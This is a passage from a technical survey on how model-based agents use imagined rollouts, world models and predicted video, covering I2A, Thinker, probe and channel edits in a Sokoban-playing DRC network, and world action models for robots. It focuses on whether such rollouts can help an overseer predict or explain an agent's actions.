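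For comparison, the paper tests an agent that scores each rollout by its predicted rewards plus a value estimate for the last state, and favours the action whose rollout scores highest. This agent did about as well as the standard agent when it used the good model, but its performance collapsed with the faulty one.

The agent that scores returns also lacks a model-free path, so the comparison changes two things at once. The faulty rollouts must still have been useful to I2A, because the standard agent, which relies on the real image alone, solves under 60% of levels. Weber and colleagues infer that I2A learned to ignore the later steps, where the errors are worst. It might also have learned to correct for common errors, for example by treating two copies of a box as one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

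Another version of I2A received predicted images but no predicted rewards. It learned more slowly, but after 3 billion training steps it solved close to 80% of levels. The standard agent never solved that many, even with as much training. The encoder had evidently learned to find signs of success or failure in the images. The rollouts helped this agent choose, but a display could not rank them by predicted reward because they contained none.

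These results show that I2A depends on its world model, but not that it picks the action whose rollout looks best to a person. They also come from comparing separately trained agents, so they don't show how a trained agent's choice would change if someone altered one of its rollouts.

A rollout's appearance is also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. Weber and colleagues let a trained I2A play whole levels inside a world model that looked nearly perfect. It solved 83% of them on the first attempt, compared with about 87% in the real game, and they attribute the gap to errors in the model.

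### An observer misled by the fifth frame

A rollout can drive an agent's choice and still mislead a person watching it. Suppose a Sokoban agent stands between two boxes and can push one left or the other right. Its world model predicts the first step accurately, but by the fifth step it often puts boxes in the wrong place. The encoder scores each predicted frame +1 if no box looks trapped and −1 if one does. After training, it multiplies the first frame's score by 2 and the other four by 0.

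| Action | First imagined frame | Fifth imagined frame | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | A box is trapped in a corner (−1) | The level looks solved (+1) | 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2 |
| Push right | Both boxes are free (+1) | A box looks trapped (−1) | 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2 |

If the agent chooses by softmax, it pushes right 98% of the time. This is correct, because pushing left really would trap the box. An observer who watches both rollouts to the end would expect the agent to push left, and might stop it from pushing right.

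If an experimenter frees the trapped box in the first frame of the left rollout, the scores become equal and the chance of pushing right falls from 98% to 50%. Changing the fifth frame of either rollout has no effect, so an experimenter who edited only that frame could wrongly conclude that the rollouts don't affect the agent's choice. Anyone testing an agent that interprets its own rollouts should therefore edit them one step at a time.

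### Learning what to ask the model

I2A learns to interpret rollouts, but its rollout policy only imitates the agent. In *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) trained the rollout policy to produce rollouts that help the agent earn more reward. They call this learning to query. The rollout policy's choices serve as queries to the model, and a useful query may test an action that the agent would never take.

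Training such a policy requires the learning signal to pass backward from the real action through the whole rollout. An imagined action such as "left" blocks the signal because it can't change by a small amount. Buesing and colleagues therefore gave the model the rollout policy's probabilities in place of a single action. The model might receive "60% left, 40% right", which is neither a possible move in the game nor an input it saw in training. They also tried a penalty that pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

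Buesing and colleagues tested these agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Agents that imagined random actions worked well. Those with a distilled rollout policy did better, and those with learned queries did slightly better still, an improvement that Buesing and colleagues call modest. Agents with an untrained world model, or with rollouts that just repeated the current state, did substantially worse than I2A.

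The agents did much better with rollouts of compressed states than with rollouts of images, even though people can interpret only the images. They also did much better with deterministic models than with models that represent chance, although the latter predicted the game more accurately. Buesing and colleagues suspect that five random samples made the agent's input too noisy.

They also designed an agent that can change the predictions as well as the questions. Its training adjusts the part of the model that represents chance, so the agent can imagine rare or even impossible events if doing so leads to better choices. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, it might imagine the ghosts moving in the most dangerous way possible and choose a route that would be safe even then. Someone watching this rollout could easily mistake it for a forecast of what the ghosts will do.

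### Thinker: imagined steps as actions

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent control its rollouts directly by treating each imagined step as an action. Before every real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps in a learned world model. At each one, it chooses a move to try and whether to return to the present situation afterwards. The system also forces a return once a rollout is five steps deep, so the agent can complete about four full rollouts before each real move.

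The agent earns reward only for real moves in the game, not for imagined steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains both, so the agent learns to imagine things that lead to better moves later.

Thinker does not leave the agent to interpret raw images. After each imagined step, the agent receives a short summary along with the model's hidden state. For each move available now, and for each one available at the imagined position, the summary gives:

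- the number of times the agent has tried it;
- the average return of the rollouts that include it;
- the highest return among those rollouts.

The summary also includes the action probabilities of a base policy, a network that learns to imitate the agent without running rollouts.

These numbers have a fixed meaning, unlike the output of I2A's encoder, but the agent can learn to use them in any way. It could copy MuZero's search, invent its own, or ignore the model. When Chung and colleagues removed the counts and returns, an agent with memory still learned to plan, though more slowly and slightly less well, because it could summarize the rollouts itself. An agent without memory or the counts and returns failed to learn to plan.

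After 50 million frames, Thinker solved 95% of Sokoban levels, compared with 57% for the same learning algorithm without a world model and 43% for I2A. Chung and colleagues tested whether the trained agent still needed its rollouts by varying the number of imagined steps at test time. The agent solved significantly more levels when it could plan. This test is more direct than the I2A comparisons because it uses a single trained policy. But a policy always trained with 19 imagined steps may also do badly with fewer because the situation is unfamiliar.

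In Atari games, the benefit of planning varied widely. The median score was 261% of human level for the full agent and 160% for the base policy. In Chopper Command, a shooting game, the full agent scored 843,973 and the base policy 43,691. In Hero, the scores were 2,988 and 2,984.

Chung and colleagues also checked which rollouts the agent followed in 20,000 Sokoban positions. Most of its real moves were those with the highest returns or the most visits, and the highest single return best predicted its choice. The best-scoring rollout is therefore a reasonable clue to why this agent moved as it did, and Chung, Niekum and Krueger later used such plans to predict its actions. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change any returns to see whether the moves would change too.

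A rollout that ends in failure may show something the agent considered and rejected. The agent often returned to the present after imagining a bad outcome, such as a box stuck for good. In Breakout, it sometimes missed the ball in its imagination and then hit it in the real game. An overseer who stopped the agent whenever a failure appeared on the screen would often interrupt it unnecessarily.

When Chung and colleagues trained the Breakout model to match every pixel equally, it produced high-quality frames but left out the ball. The ball takes up only a few pixels, so omitting it barely increased the training error. They avoided this by comparing predicted and real frames through the network that estimates values and actions, which gives more weight to details that matter for play.

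Thinker has to imagine before every move. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained an agent that also learns when to imagine. It has 20 seconds to reach a goal in a small maze as many times as it can. Each real step uses 0.4 seconds of that time, and each rollout of up to eight steps uses 0.12 seconds. The imagined actions, and whether they reached the goal, become inputs to the agent's network through learned weights. After training, about 30% of the agent's decisions were to run a rollout. A display of this agent's rollouts would be blank for the moves it made without imagining, and filling the gap with a newly generated rollout would misrepresent how it chose those moves.

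### Replacing the imagined images of a trained agent

No published study seems to have edited the rollouts of a trained I2A or Thinker agent and measured how its choices changed. The closest experiment uses a newer kind of agent, built on a large model that handles text and images.

Six of the nine such models that Qian and colleagues tested succeeded less often on average in the game and robot tasks when they had a simulator. Requiring the models to simulate before acting reduced success further, and the models that called the simulator most often in a task tended to fail.

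*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a model that learns to use rollouts, first from examples and then from reward. Agima proposes an action, generates an image of the result, then uses the image to choose the next action. In the main test, it planned and carried out five moves at a time before observing the real state again. The test tasks were harder than those in training. In Sokoban, for example, Agima was trained with two boxes and tested with four.

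The researchers then replaced the generated images while keeping the same trained model and the same puzzles. They also tested a separate agent trained to choose actions without generating images. The table shows how often each version succeeded:

| Images used for planning | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
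| Blank grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The last real image, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| True images of each result | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |
| None (separate agent) | 2% | 1% | 23% | 1% |

Only the imagined images changed between the first four rows, so they clearly affect what Agima does. The grey images are the weakest evidence that Agima uses what the images show, because such strange input may simply have disrupted it. In the maze, Agima did worse with grey images than the agent that had never used images.

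The true images are much better evidence because they look like the images Agima learned from, and the improvement is what one would expect if Agima plans with the predicted positions. The small gain in Sokoban suggests that its predictions there were already good enough and that most of the remaining failures had other causes.

The result may not carry over to I2A, which sees the real board before every move and can fall back on its model-free path. Agima sees generated images instead of the real world for four moves out of five, so losing them deprives it of observations, not just advice.

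The researchers also replaced whole sets of images and measured success rather than individual choices. They did not test whether a specific change, such as a trapped box, would make Agima reject a plan. Its behaviour on Sokoban suggests that it might. After reinforcement learning, Agima produced a second plan only when it had rated the first a failure, and at least 95% of those rejected plans did fail when the researchers carried them out. Adding a trapped box to the imagined images of a sound plan would show whether the images cause the rejection.

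## Sokoban agents: reading a plan compared with simulating the agent

MuZero and Thinker produce rollouts when choosing a move, and an observer can start with these to predict what the agent will do next. Most model-free agents don't produce rollouts, but an observer can search their activations for signs of a plan, or train a separate world model and run the agent inside it. Chung and colleagues compare the first method to recording an animal's brain activity, and the second to placing the animal in an artificial world and watching what it does. Their paper, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tests both methods in Sokoban.

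### Predicting the next five moves

The researchers trained MuZero, Thinker and two model-free agents, DRC and IMPALA, for 25 million steps each. DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) behaves in some ways as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues found internal plans in an agent of this kind. IMPALA is a standard model-free agent that shows no such behaviour.

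For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained networks to predict the five moves after the agent's current one, given that move and the current board. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty tile blue, and the network had to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue tile worked like any other empty tile and had no effect on the reward.

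Some predictors received only the board and the current move. Others also received part of the agent's internal computation:

| Agent | What the predictor also received | Gain in predicting five moves | Gain in predicting the blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The most visited line of its search | Large | Large |
| Thinker | All its rollouts and their summaries | Large | Large |
| DRC | Its memory after every round of computation | Moderate | None |
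| IMPALA | Its last convolutional layer | Small or moderate | None |

When trained on 50,000 recorded steps, the predictor for MuZero improved from 40% to 87% accuracy. If the five moves were equally hard to predict and the errors independent, accuracy for a single move would have risen from 83% to 97%. The researchers describe the gain for IMPALA as moderate in the paper but minimal in their conference slides.

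The gains for DRC and IMPALA are hard to interpret because the activations may contain a plan, or they may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. Chung and colleagues left this open. The activations didn't help with the blue tile, probably because neither agent needs to represent something that never affects its reward. A world model can learn to predict such details anyway, which matters to an overseer if the designers left something important out of the reward.

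The researchers then simulated DRC and IMPALA, giving the predictor a five-step rollout of the agent in a separate world model. One rollout was enough, because the model was deterministic and the agents always took their most probable move. These predictors did better than those given the plans of MuZero and Thinker, and they were also very good at predicting the blue tile.

Chung and colleagues did not simulate the two planners, because both already produce rollouts and simulating them would have required a better model. A simulated planner has to plan again at every simulated step, so predicting five moves with plans five steps deep needs a model that stays accurate for ten steps. The main comparison is therefore between plans read from some agents and simulations of others, and some agents may be more predictable than others. The ranking is clearer for DRC alone. Reading its activations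 worked less well than reading the planners' plans, while simulating it worked better.

### Inaccurate simulators

The simulations did well because Sokoban has simple rules and the world models learned them almost perfectly. To see what happens with worse models, the researchers repeated the experiment under three separate handicaps:

- The world model was a much smaller network.
- The game ignored the agent's move 25% of the time. The model predicted a single outcome for each move, so it could not represent this.
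- The game drew the character up to one square away from its true position.

Accuracy at predicting moves generally fell less for plans read from MuZero and Thinker than for simulations of DRC and IMPALA. When the game ignores a quarter of all moves, the chance that five in a row take effect is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so a rollout in which every move works usually mispredicts the agent's position.

A planner's errors are partly visible in its plan. If MuZero sets off along a blocked route because its model shows the route as open, its plan will still have correctly predicted that move. MuZero's search also depends more on accurate values and rewards than on accurate boards. A simulated model-free agent depends on the predicted boards, and if those boards look unlike anything in its training, it may make moves in the simulation that it would never make in the real game.

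The results for the blue tile were mixed. Chung and colleagues suspect that the inaccurate models often put the character in the wrong position relative to the tile, so that even a plan with the right moves didn't help.

They conjecture that reading the agent's internal computation will usually beat simulation unless the world model is very close to reality. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one game and the two methods were never tried on the same planner. Another practical drawback of simulation is that the world model has to generate the agent's inputs, which is easy for a Sokoban board and much harder for a car's cameras.

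### Accurate forecasts from unused rollouts

Simulation can predict an agent perfectly whatever role rollouts play in its choices. Let s be the situation, including any memory the agent carries, and let T be the rules that determine what follows from a move. An agent that never chooses at random then produces its future by repeating two steps:

a_t = π(s_t)

s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

A simulation replaces T with a learned model T̂. If T̂ equals T, the simulated moves match the real ones at every step. This holds whatever happens inside the policy π, which could be a lookup table or an elaborate planner. A high score therefore shows that T̂ is accurate and that the observer has the right policy.

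The separate world models were not connected to DRC or IMPALA, so no agent had used the rollouts that best predicted behaviour in the study.

MuZero searches again before every move, so the five moves that the predictor had to forecast came from later searches. MuZero's 87% shows that these moves mostly continue the line that the present search favours.

### The plan inside DRC

DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. For every square, each of the network's three layers keeps two sets of 32 numbers, and researchers call each of the 32 positions a channel. Before every move, the network updates all three layers in each of three rounds, called ticks. An update at one square draws mainly on the neighbouring squares, so information spreads across the board gradually. The memory carries over to the next move.

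Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent stores its plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from the numbers stored there: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never". A probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself, and it did far better than a probe given only the board.

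When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some changed as they grew. In one level, the early arrows took a box down a corridor where it would have kept the agent from reaching another box, but within a few ticks they switched to a longer route. The network also adapted when the researchers added a wall across a planned route. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and in two of the five published examples the plan did not change.

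These are selected examples from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make plans easy to see. The researchers also ran a more systematic test, using levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor. Another target lies at the entrance, and the agent starts next to a second box that it can push onto this target immediately. Doing so blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. They made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and let the agent compute for up to five steps before moving.

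The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridors were 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when they were 14 squares long. In examples with the longest corridors, the arrows spread backward from the far end, and once they reached the entrance, the plan to block it disappeared. A fixed rule such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target" would not produce this pattern.

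### Editing the plan

To test whether the arrows affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues edited them while leaving the board unchanged. A probe has a vector w for each answer. Adding w for "never" to the memory g at a square makes the network represent that square as one the agent will not use:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added "never" along the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. The agent chose a path for itself in half the levels and for a box in the other half. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

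| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe edit | Agent's path, random edit | Box's path, probe edit | Box's path, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the agent's path worked almost every time. The result for boxes is weakest at layer 1, where random edits also often produced the long route. At layer 3, the edits produced it far more often than random ones did. After a successful edit, the arrows elsewhere on the board changed to match the new route, so the network had apparently built a new plan around the edit.

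DRC therefore passes a kind of intervention test that the separate simulator fails by design. The test is narrow, though, because each set of 200 levels has only 25 distinct designs, each in eight orientations, and every level offers exactly two sensible routes.

### Information that predicts moves but hardly affects them

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tests a DRC network on much harder levels from a standard collection. Under its definition, a network causally represents a plan only if a simple probe can extract the agent's future actions from the network's memory and editing that memory changes the actions to match.

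Their edit is the smallest change to the memory h that raises the probe's score for a chosen answer to a target α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for that answer. If the score h·p is already above α, the edit does nothing. The researchers also set the scores of competing directions to zero. They evaluated each probe's predictions of the future using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect probe. They also measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

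| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicts the agent's next box well, but editing the activations it reads almost never changes the agent's choice. Finding a prediction in the activations is therefore not enough to show that the agent acts on it, though information from inside the agent is easier to mistake for a cause than information from outside it.

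The average for pushes is low partly because many edits specified disastrous moves, such as pushing a box against a wall from which it could never reach a target, and DRC often resisted them. One would hope for this resistance in an agent that checks its plans, but it means the average alone greatly understates the plan's influence. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box.

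Edits to the agent's own path worked 7.1% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues and over 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues. Bush and colleagues edited whole routes on simple levels and maintained the edits throughout, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square. The surrounding squares still held the old plan, which may have overridden the edit. When the researchers stopped editing, DRC usually formed a better plan and followed it.

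The probe for pushes correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance, so the modest gain that Chung and colleagues got from DRC's memory seems surprising. Training may explain part of the difference. Their agent trained for 25 million steps, compared with 250 million for the one that Bush and colleagues studied and 2 billion for this one. Extra thinking time helped the 2-billion-step agent more and more over its first 70 million steps, so a DRC trained for 25 million may have had only a rudimentary plan. The general-purpose predictor also had to learn which parts of the memory mattered, whereas the probes were built to detect box movements.

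### Reading the plan directly

A probe combines many numbers, some of which may correlate with the plan without being part of it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the same DRC network more simply by inspecting its channels directly. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in one of its two sets of memory hold parts of planned paths. When a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, for example, the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can plan to push one box right and a later box down from the same square.

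To test how much the agent depends on the path channels, the researchers erased their values from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The path channels outnumber the others, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

They then edited channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action:

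| What the researchers edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Planned paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Planned paths of the agent | 53.2% |
| Planned paths of boxes, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Planned paths of the agent, through a probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores come from editing the channels for the next move, but these scores are the weakest evidence of planning. Those channels lie just before the network's output and contain nothing about later moves, so editing them is close to replacing the action. The 86.3% for the box channels is stronger evidence because those channels also predict pushes far in the future. Agent paths score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

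Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". The gap between 20.7% and 53.2% supports this conclusion for the agent's own path. But for boxes, the probe scored 82.5% and the channels 86.3%, with margins of error of more than two points either way, so the probe evidently found much of what drives the agent.

### How the network builds and abandons a path

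The weights that connect the path channels extend the plan. If a "box right" channel is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. They are part of a world model because they encode where a move leads, although nobody trained the network to predict anything about the board. Other weights extend paths backward from the targets, and weaker ones let a path turn a corner.

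Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and weaken it square by square until another route can replace it. The researchers confirmed this in a level where a path runs into a wall. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network's plan went straight through it. Across 512 levels, similar edits stopped a path from weakening 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for near ones. When two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the other.

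The 2024 study found little sign that DRC holds several plans at once and compares them, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this way. The later work revises this conclusion by showing that two routes for the same box are active together until only one remains active. But the network does not seem to compare the routes by adding up the rewards along each one, as MuZero does.

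In one experiment, researchers gave DRC a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. Before it started, they wrote both routes into its memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. DRC completed both and chose the longer one, although it loses 0.1 points per step. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it chose the short one. DRC usually finds short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete, not because it measures their length.

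Four more networks with the same design, trained independently, developed similar channels and connections. The researchers have not shown that other designs plan this way, and they can't yet explain how DRC decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

### When the simulation shows a different route

DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level. An accurate simulation would predict the circle but not explain why the agent wastes steps when each one loses points. The circles give the network time to finish its plan. The 2024 study examined the network's internals and found that its plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster while it lasted. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers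 replaced a particular circle with waiting, the agent then made the same moves it had originally made after the circle for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of levels.

A simulation can also show the wrong route even when its model of the game is perfect. Suppose an overseer forecasts what DRC will do in the level with the two planted routes by copying the board and the network's weights into a simulator, but starts the simulated agent with an empty memory. The simulated agent would most likely take the route of 7 squares, since DRC normally finds the shorter one. The real agent, with the planted routes in its memory, pushes the box along the route of 13, so the forecast would be wrong from the point where the routes divide.

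Copying the agent's memory as well would correct the forecast. Editing the simulated rollout still would not change the real agent's route, but weakening that route in the path channels could make the agent push the box the other way.

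## Robot policies that generate video of the future along with their actions

Some recent robot policies generate video of the future that anyone can watch, whereas researchers had to work out how to read DRC's plan from patterns in its memory. A world action model (WAM) is a robot policy trained to predict future video together with actions. Developers usually start with a network that has learned to generate video from a large collection of clips. They then train it on recordings of people operating a robot, so that it learns to imitate the operators' actions and predict what the robot's cameras will record. The video usually comes without predicted rewards, so it doesn't show how good the predicted future is.

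### How a WAM generates video and actions

Most WAMs generate both by denoising. Training mixes clean data x, such as a stretch of video or a series of actions, with random noise ε:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x + τ ε

At τ = 0 the data are clean, and at τ = 1 only noise remains. The network learns to predict ε − x, the change from the data to the noise. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and takes steps, often ten, in the opposite direction. For example, if the correct action is 2 and the noise is 6, the halfway mixture is 4. The network should predict 6 − 2 = 4, and subtracting half of this prediction from the mixture gives the correct action, 2.

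The robot generates a chunk of actions, carries out some or all of them, and then looks at the scene again. Inside the network, each action and each small region of the compressed video is a token, a vector of numbers. According to *Complementary Future Token Pruning for World Action Models* (2026), video tokens far outnumber action tokens and take up most of the computing time. Developers therefore have a strong reason to skip the video if they can.

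An attention mask determines which tokens can use information from which others, so it controls whether the future video can affect the action.

### Four ways to connect video and action

Some policies generate the video first, then use an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one image to the next, to turn the video into actions. The actions depend on the video by design, but they may not match it closely. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calls this translation faithful if carrying out the actions reproduces the predicted video. Its experiments show that ordinary inverse dynamics models can become less faithful when training data are scarce or the robot has many joints to control. *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) deliberately lets the actions depart from the video by also giving its action model real camera images, so the model can correct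 spatial errors in the video.

*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a variant in which the action model uses the video network's intermediate activations, and the network never finishes the video. This is faster, but people can't easily check whether those activations represent a meaningful future.

Other policies denoise video and actions together. The video and the action can influence each other at every denoising step, so a video that matches the action could be a cause of the action, a result of it, or both.

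A policy can also choose the action first and then predict video from it. *Magic-W0* (2026) tested this direction of influence by swapping in actions from another example while keeping the scene, the task and the robot's state the same, and the model's predictions of future motion and scene content changed. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) found a similar effect in another policy. An overseer needs to know whether the predicted future influences the choice of action, which these tests don't show.

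Finally, video prediction can be a training task only. The policy learns from predicting video but generates none when it acts.

| Connection | Can the action depend on the video shown? |
|---|---|
| Video first, then action | Yes, by design |
| Both generated together | Yes, if the mask allows it, but the amount is unknown without a test |
| Action first, then video | No, because the action is already fixed |
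| Video prediction in training only | No, even if someone generates a video for display |

A bad predicted future has opposite effects on a planner and a video-first policy. Suppose an experimenter at the fork in the maze replaces the prediction with one where the robot goes left and falls into a pit. A planner goes right to avoid the low return. A video-first policy goes left, because its inverse dynamics model computes the actions that would produce the video. A pit in such a policy's video is therefore a sign that the robot is heading toward it, not that it will avoid it.

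*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) traces this difference to what the policies learn. A planner needs to predict what would follow from each of several actions and compare the results. A policy trained by imitation predicts the future that went with the operators' behaviour, then infers the action. If v is the video, its overall action probabilities are

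p(a | o) = ∫ p(v | o) p(a | o, v) dv

Suppose operators at the fork went left 70% of the time. A perfect video-first policy generates a video of going left in 70% of its runs and always follows the video it generated. A policy that imitates the operators without video also goes left 70% of the time. The two have the same success rate, even though the video determines every choice the first one makes. So equal success rates with and without video are not evidence that the video has no effect on the action.

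### Fast-WAM: removing the video when the robot acts

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether WAMs benefit from generating video when they act or only from learning to predict it. They trained four versions of a 6-billion-parameter model and tested them on two simulated benchmarks. RoboTwin has more than 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO has 40 for a single arm.

| Version | Video generated when acting | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
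|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

The first three versions performed about equally well, while removing video from training caused a much larger drop. The gap was wider when a real robot folded towels, where the version trained without video succeeded only 10% of the time, far less often than the other three. The video-first version had the highest success rate, but Fast-WAM finished faster and took 190 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, compared with 810 for the video-first version.

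Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction helps mainly by improving what the network learns about the world. Like Dreamer's actor, Fast-WAM benefits from prediction during training and acts without it. However, Fast-WAM learns by predicting recorded video, while Dreamer's actor learns from imagined rollouts.

Fast-WAM's attention mask prevents information in the future video from reaching the actions, even during training. Engineers could keep running the video network and display its predictions, but these would be post-hoc rollouts, like those of the fixed policy at the fork.

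The averages are similar, but results on individual tasks differ widely. In RoboTwin's standard scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, compared with 52% for the joint version and 50% for the video-first version. Fast-WAM did worst at moving a stapler onto a pad, succeeding in 77% of trials, compared with 85% for the joint version and 89% for the video-first version. With 100 trials per task, chance variation between trials can't explain a gap of 40 points, but other differences between separately trained networks could.

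*Utility-WAM* (2026) avoids this problem by running the same trained network twice, once with the action tokens using the generated future and once with that route blocked, and measuring the change in success. A negative change means the generated future made the robot perform worse. The blocked route is part of the design, so the network also learns to act without the future.

### Unfamiliar conditions

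Fast-WAM's tests resembled its training. Its RoboTwin training data, for example, included 25,000 demonstrations in scenes with randomized clutter, lighting and backgrounds. On a public leaderboard that allows only 50 training demonstrations per task, all in standard scenes, Fast-WAM scores 77.8% in standard scenes and 1.9% in randomized ones, according to figures collected in *GreenWAM*.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested whether generated futures help in unfamiliar conditions. They compared Fast-WAM with its joint version, using the same architecture, data and amount of training for both:

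| Test | Joint version, with future video | Fast-WAM, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no training data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

In the last row, both networks had learned to predict video of the new tasks without seeing which actions the robot took. Only the network whose action tokens could use the future tokens turned this knowledge into successful actions.

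Yet the robot did not need a finished video. Zhou and colleagues tested the trained joint version on one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, running its video network for only the first of ten denoising steps. At that step the future tokens are pure noise, although the network also has the present image and the instruction. The robot still outperformed Fast-WAM by 26.4 percentage points in changed conditions and 89.8 on new tasks with video. Running the other nine steps added at most 1.8 points.

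When Zhou and colleagues trained versions that used zeros or learned vectors in place of the noise, success on the new tasks fell from 97.2% to about 10%, so giving the action network more tokens does not alone explain the result. They suggest noise works because the video network learned to turn noise into video, and its first pass therefore prepares a future that the action network can use.

Simple-WAM is a policy built around this single pass. It needs 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the joint version, and succeeded more often in most generalization tests. An overseer could run the remaining steps to get a clear picture, but Simple-WAM would not have used that picture to choose its actions. The picture would show where the first pass was leading, but could also contain details that the later steps added.

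### GlanceWAM: a picture from three seconds ahead

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found in *GlanceWAM* that a robot policy benefits from predicting a single image from about three seconds ahead. The policy uses this image to choose roughly four chunks of actions, each 0.8 seconds long. The image isn't conditioned on the actions that follow, so it serves as a goal. The policy uses it in compressed form, and the researchers decode it only for display.

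On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 64.4% without the image to 72.2% with it. Adding the image accounted for 7.1 points of the 7.8-point gain, and taking information from four of the network's layers instead of one accounted for the other 0.7. Two repeated training runs with the image reached 71.4% and 71.2%.

GlanceWAM may have gained more than the Fast-WAM variants partly because of how far ahead it predicts. It succeeded 71.6% of the time with an image three seconds ahead and 66.3% with one 1.4 seconds ahead. Many other WAMs predict only to the end of the current chunk of actions, and the scene may hardly change in that time. RoboCasa also tests robots in kitchens and with objects that were absent from training, so the gain fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that futures help most in unfamiliar conditions.

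Wang, An and colleagues then tested a trained policy by setting all the tokens of the predicted image to zero. Success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%, below the 64.4% of the policy trained without such images. When they kept the correct image but labeled it as only one frame ahead, success fell to 61.8%. These results show that the policy depends on both the image and its timing. Neither test shows that the robot would head for a different destination if the image showed one.

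### Corrupting and reversing the generated future

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, reports the most detailed interventions, comparing six ways of connecting video and action. In two matched pairs, the policies differed in whether action tokens could use the generated future. Using it raised success by 16.1 and 14.9 points on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions of LIBERO's tasks, but lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points on familiar tasks in RoboCasa-GR1, a simulation of a humanoid robot at a table.

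These comparisons also involve separately trained policies, so the researchers then edited the generated future inside the two policies that had access to it. That future consists of two slots of compressed video, one later than the other.

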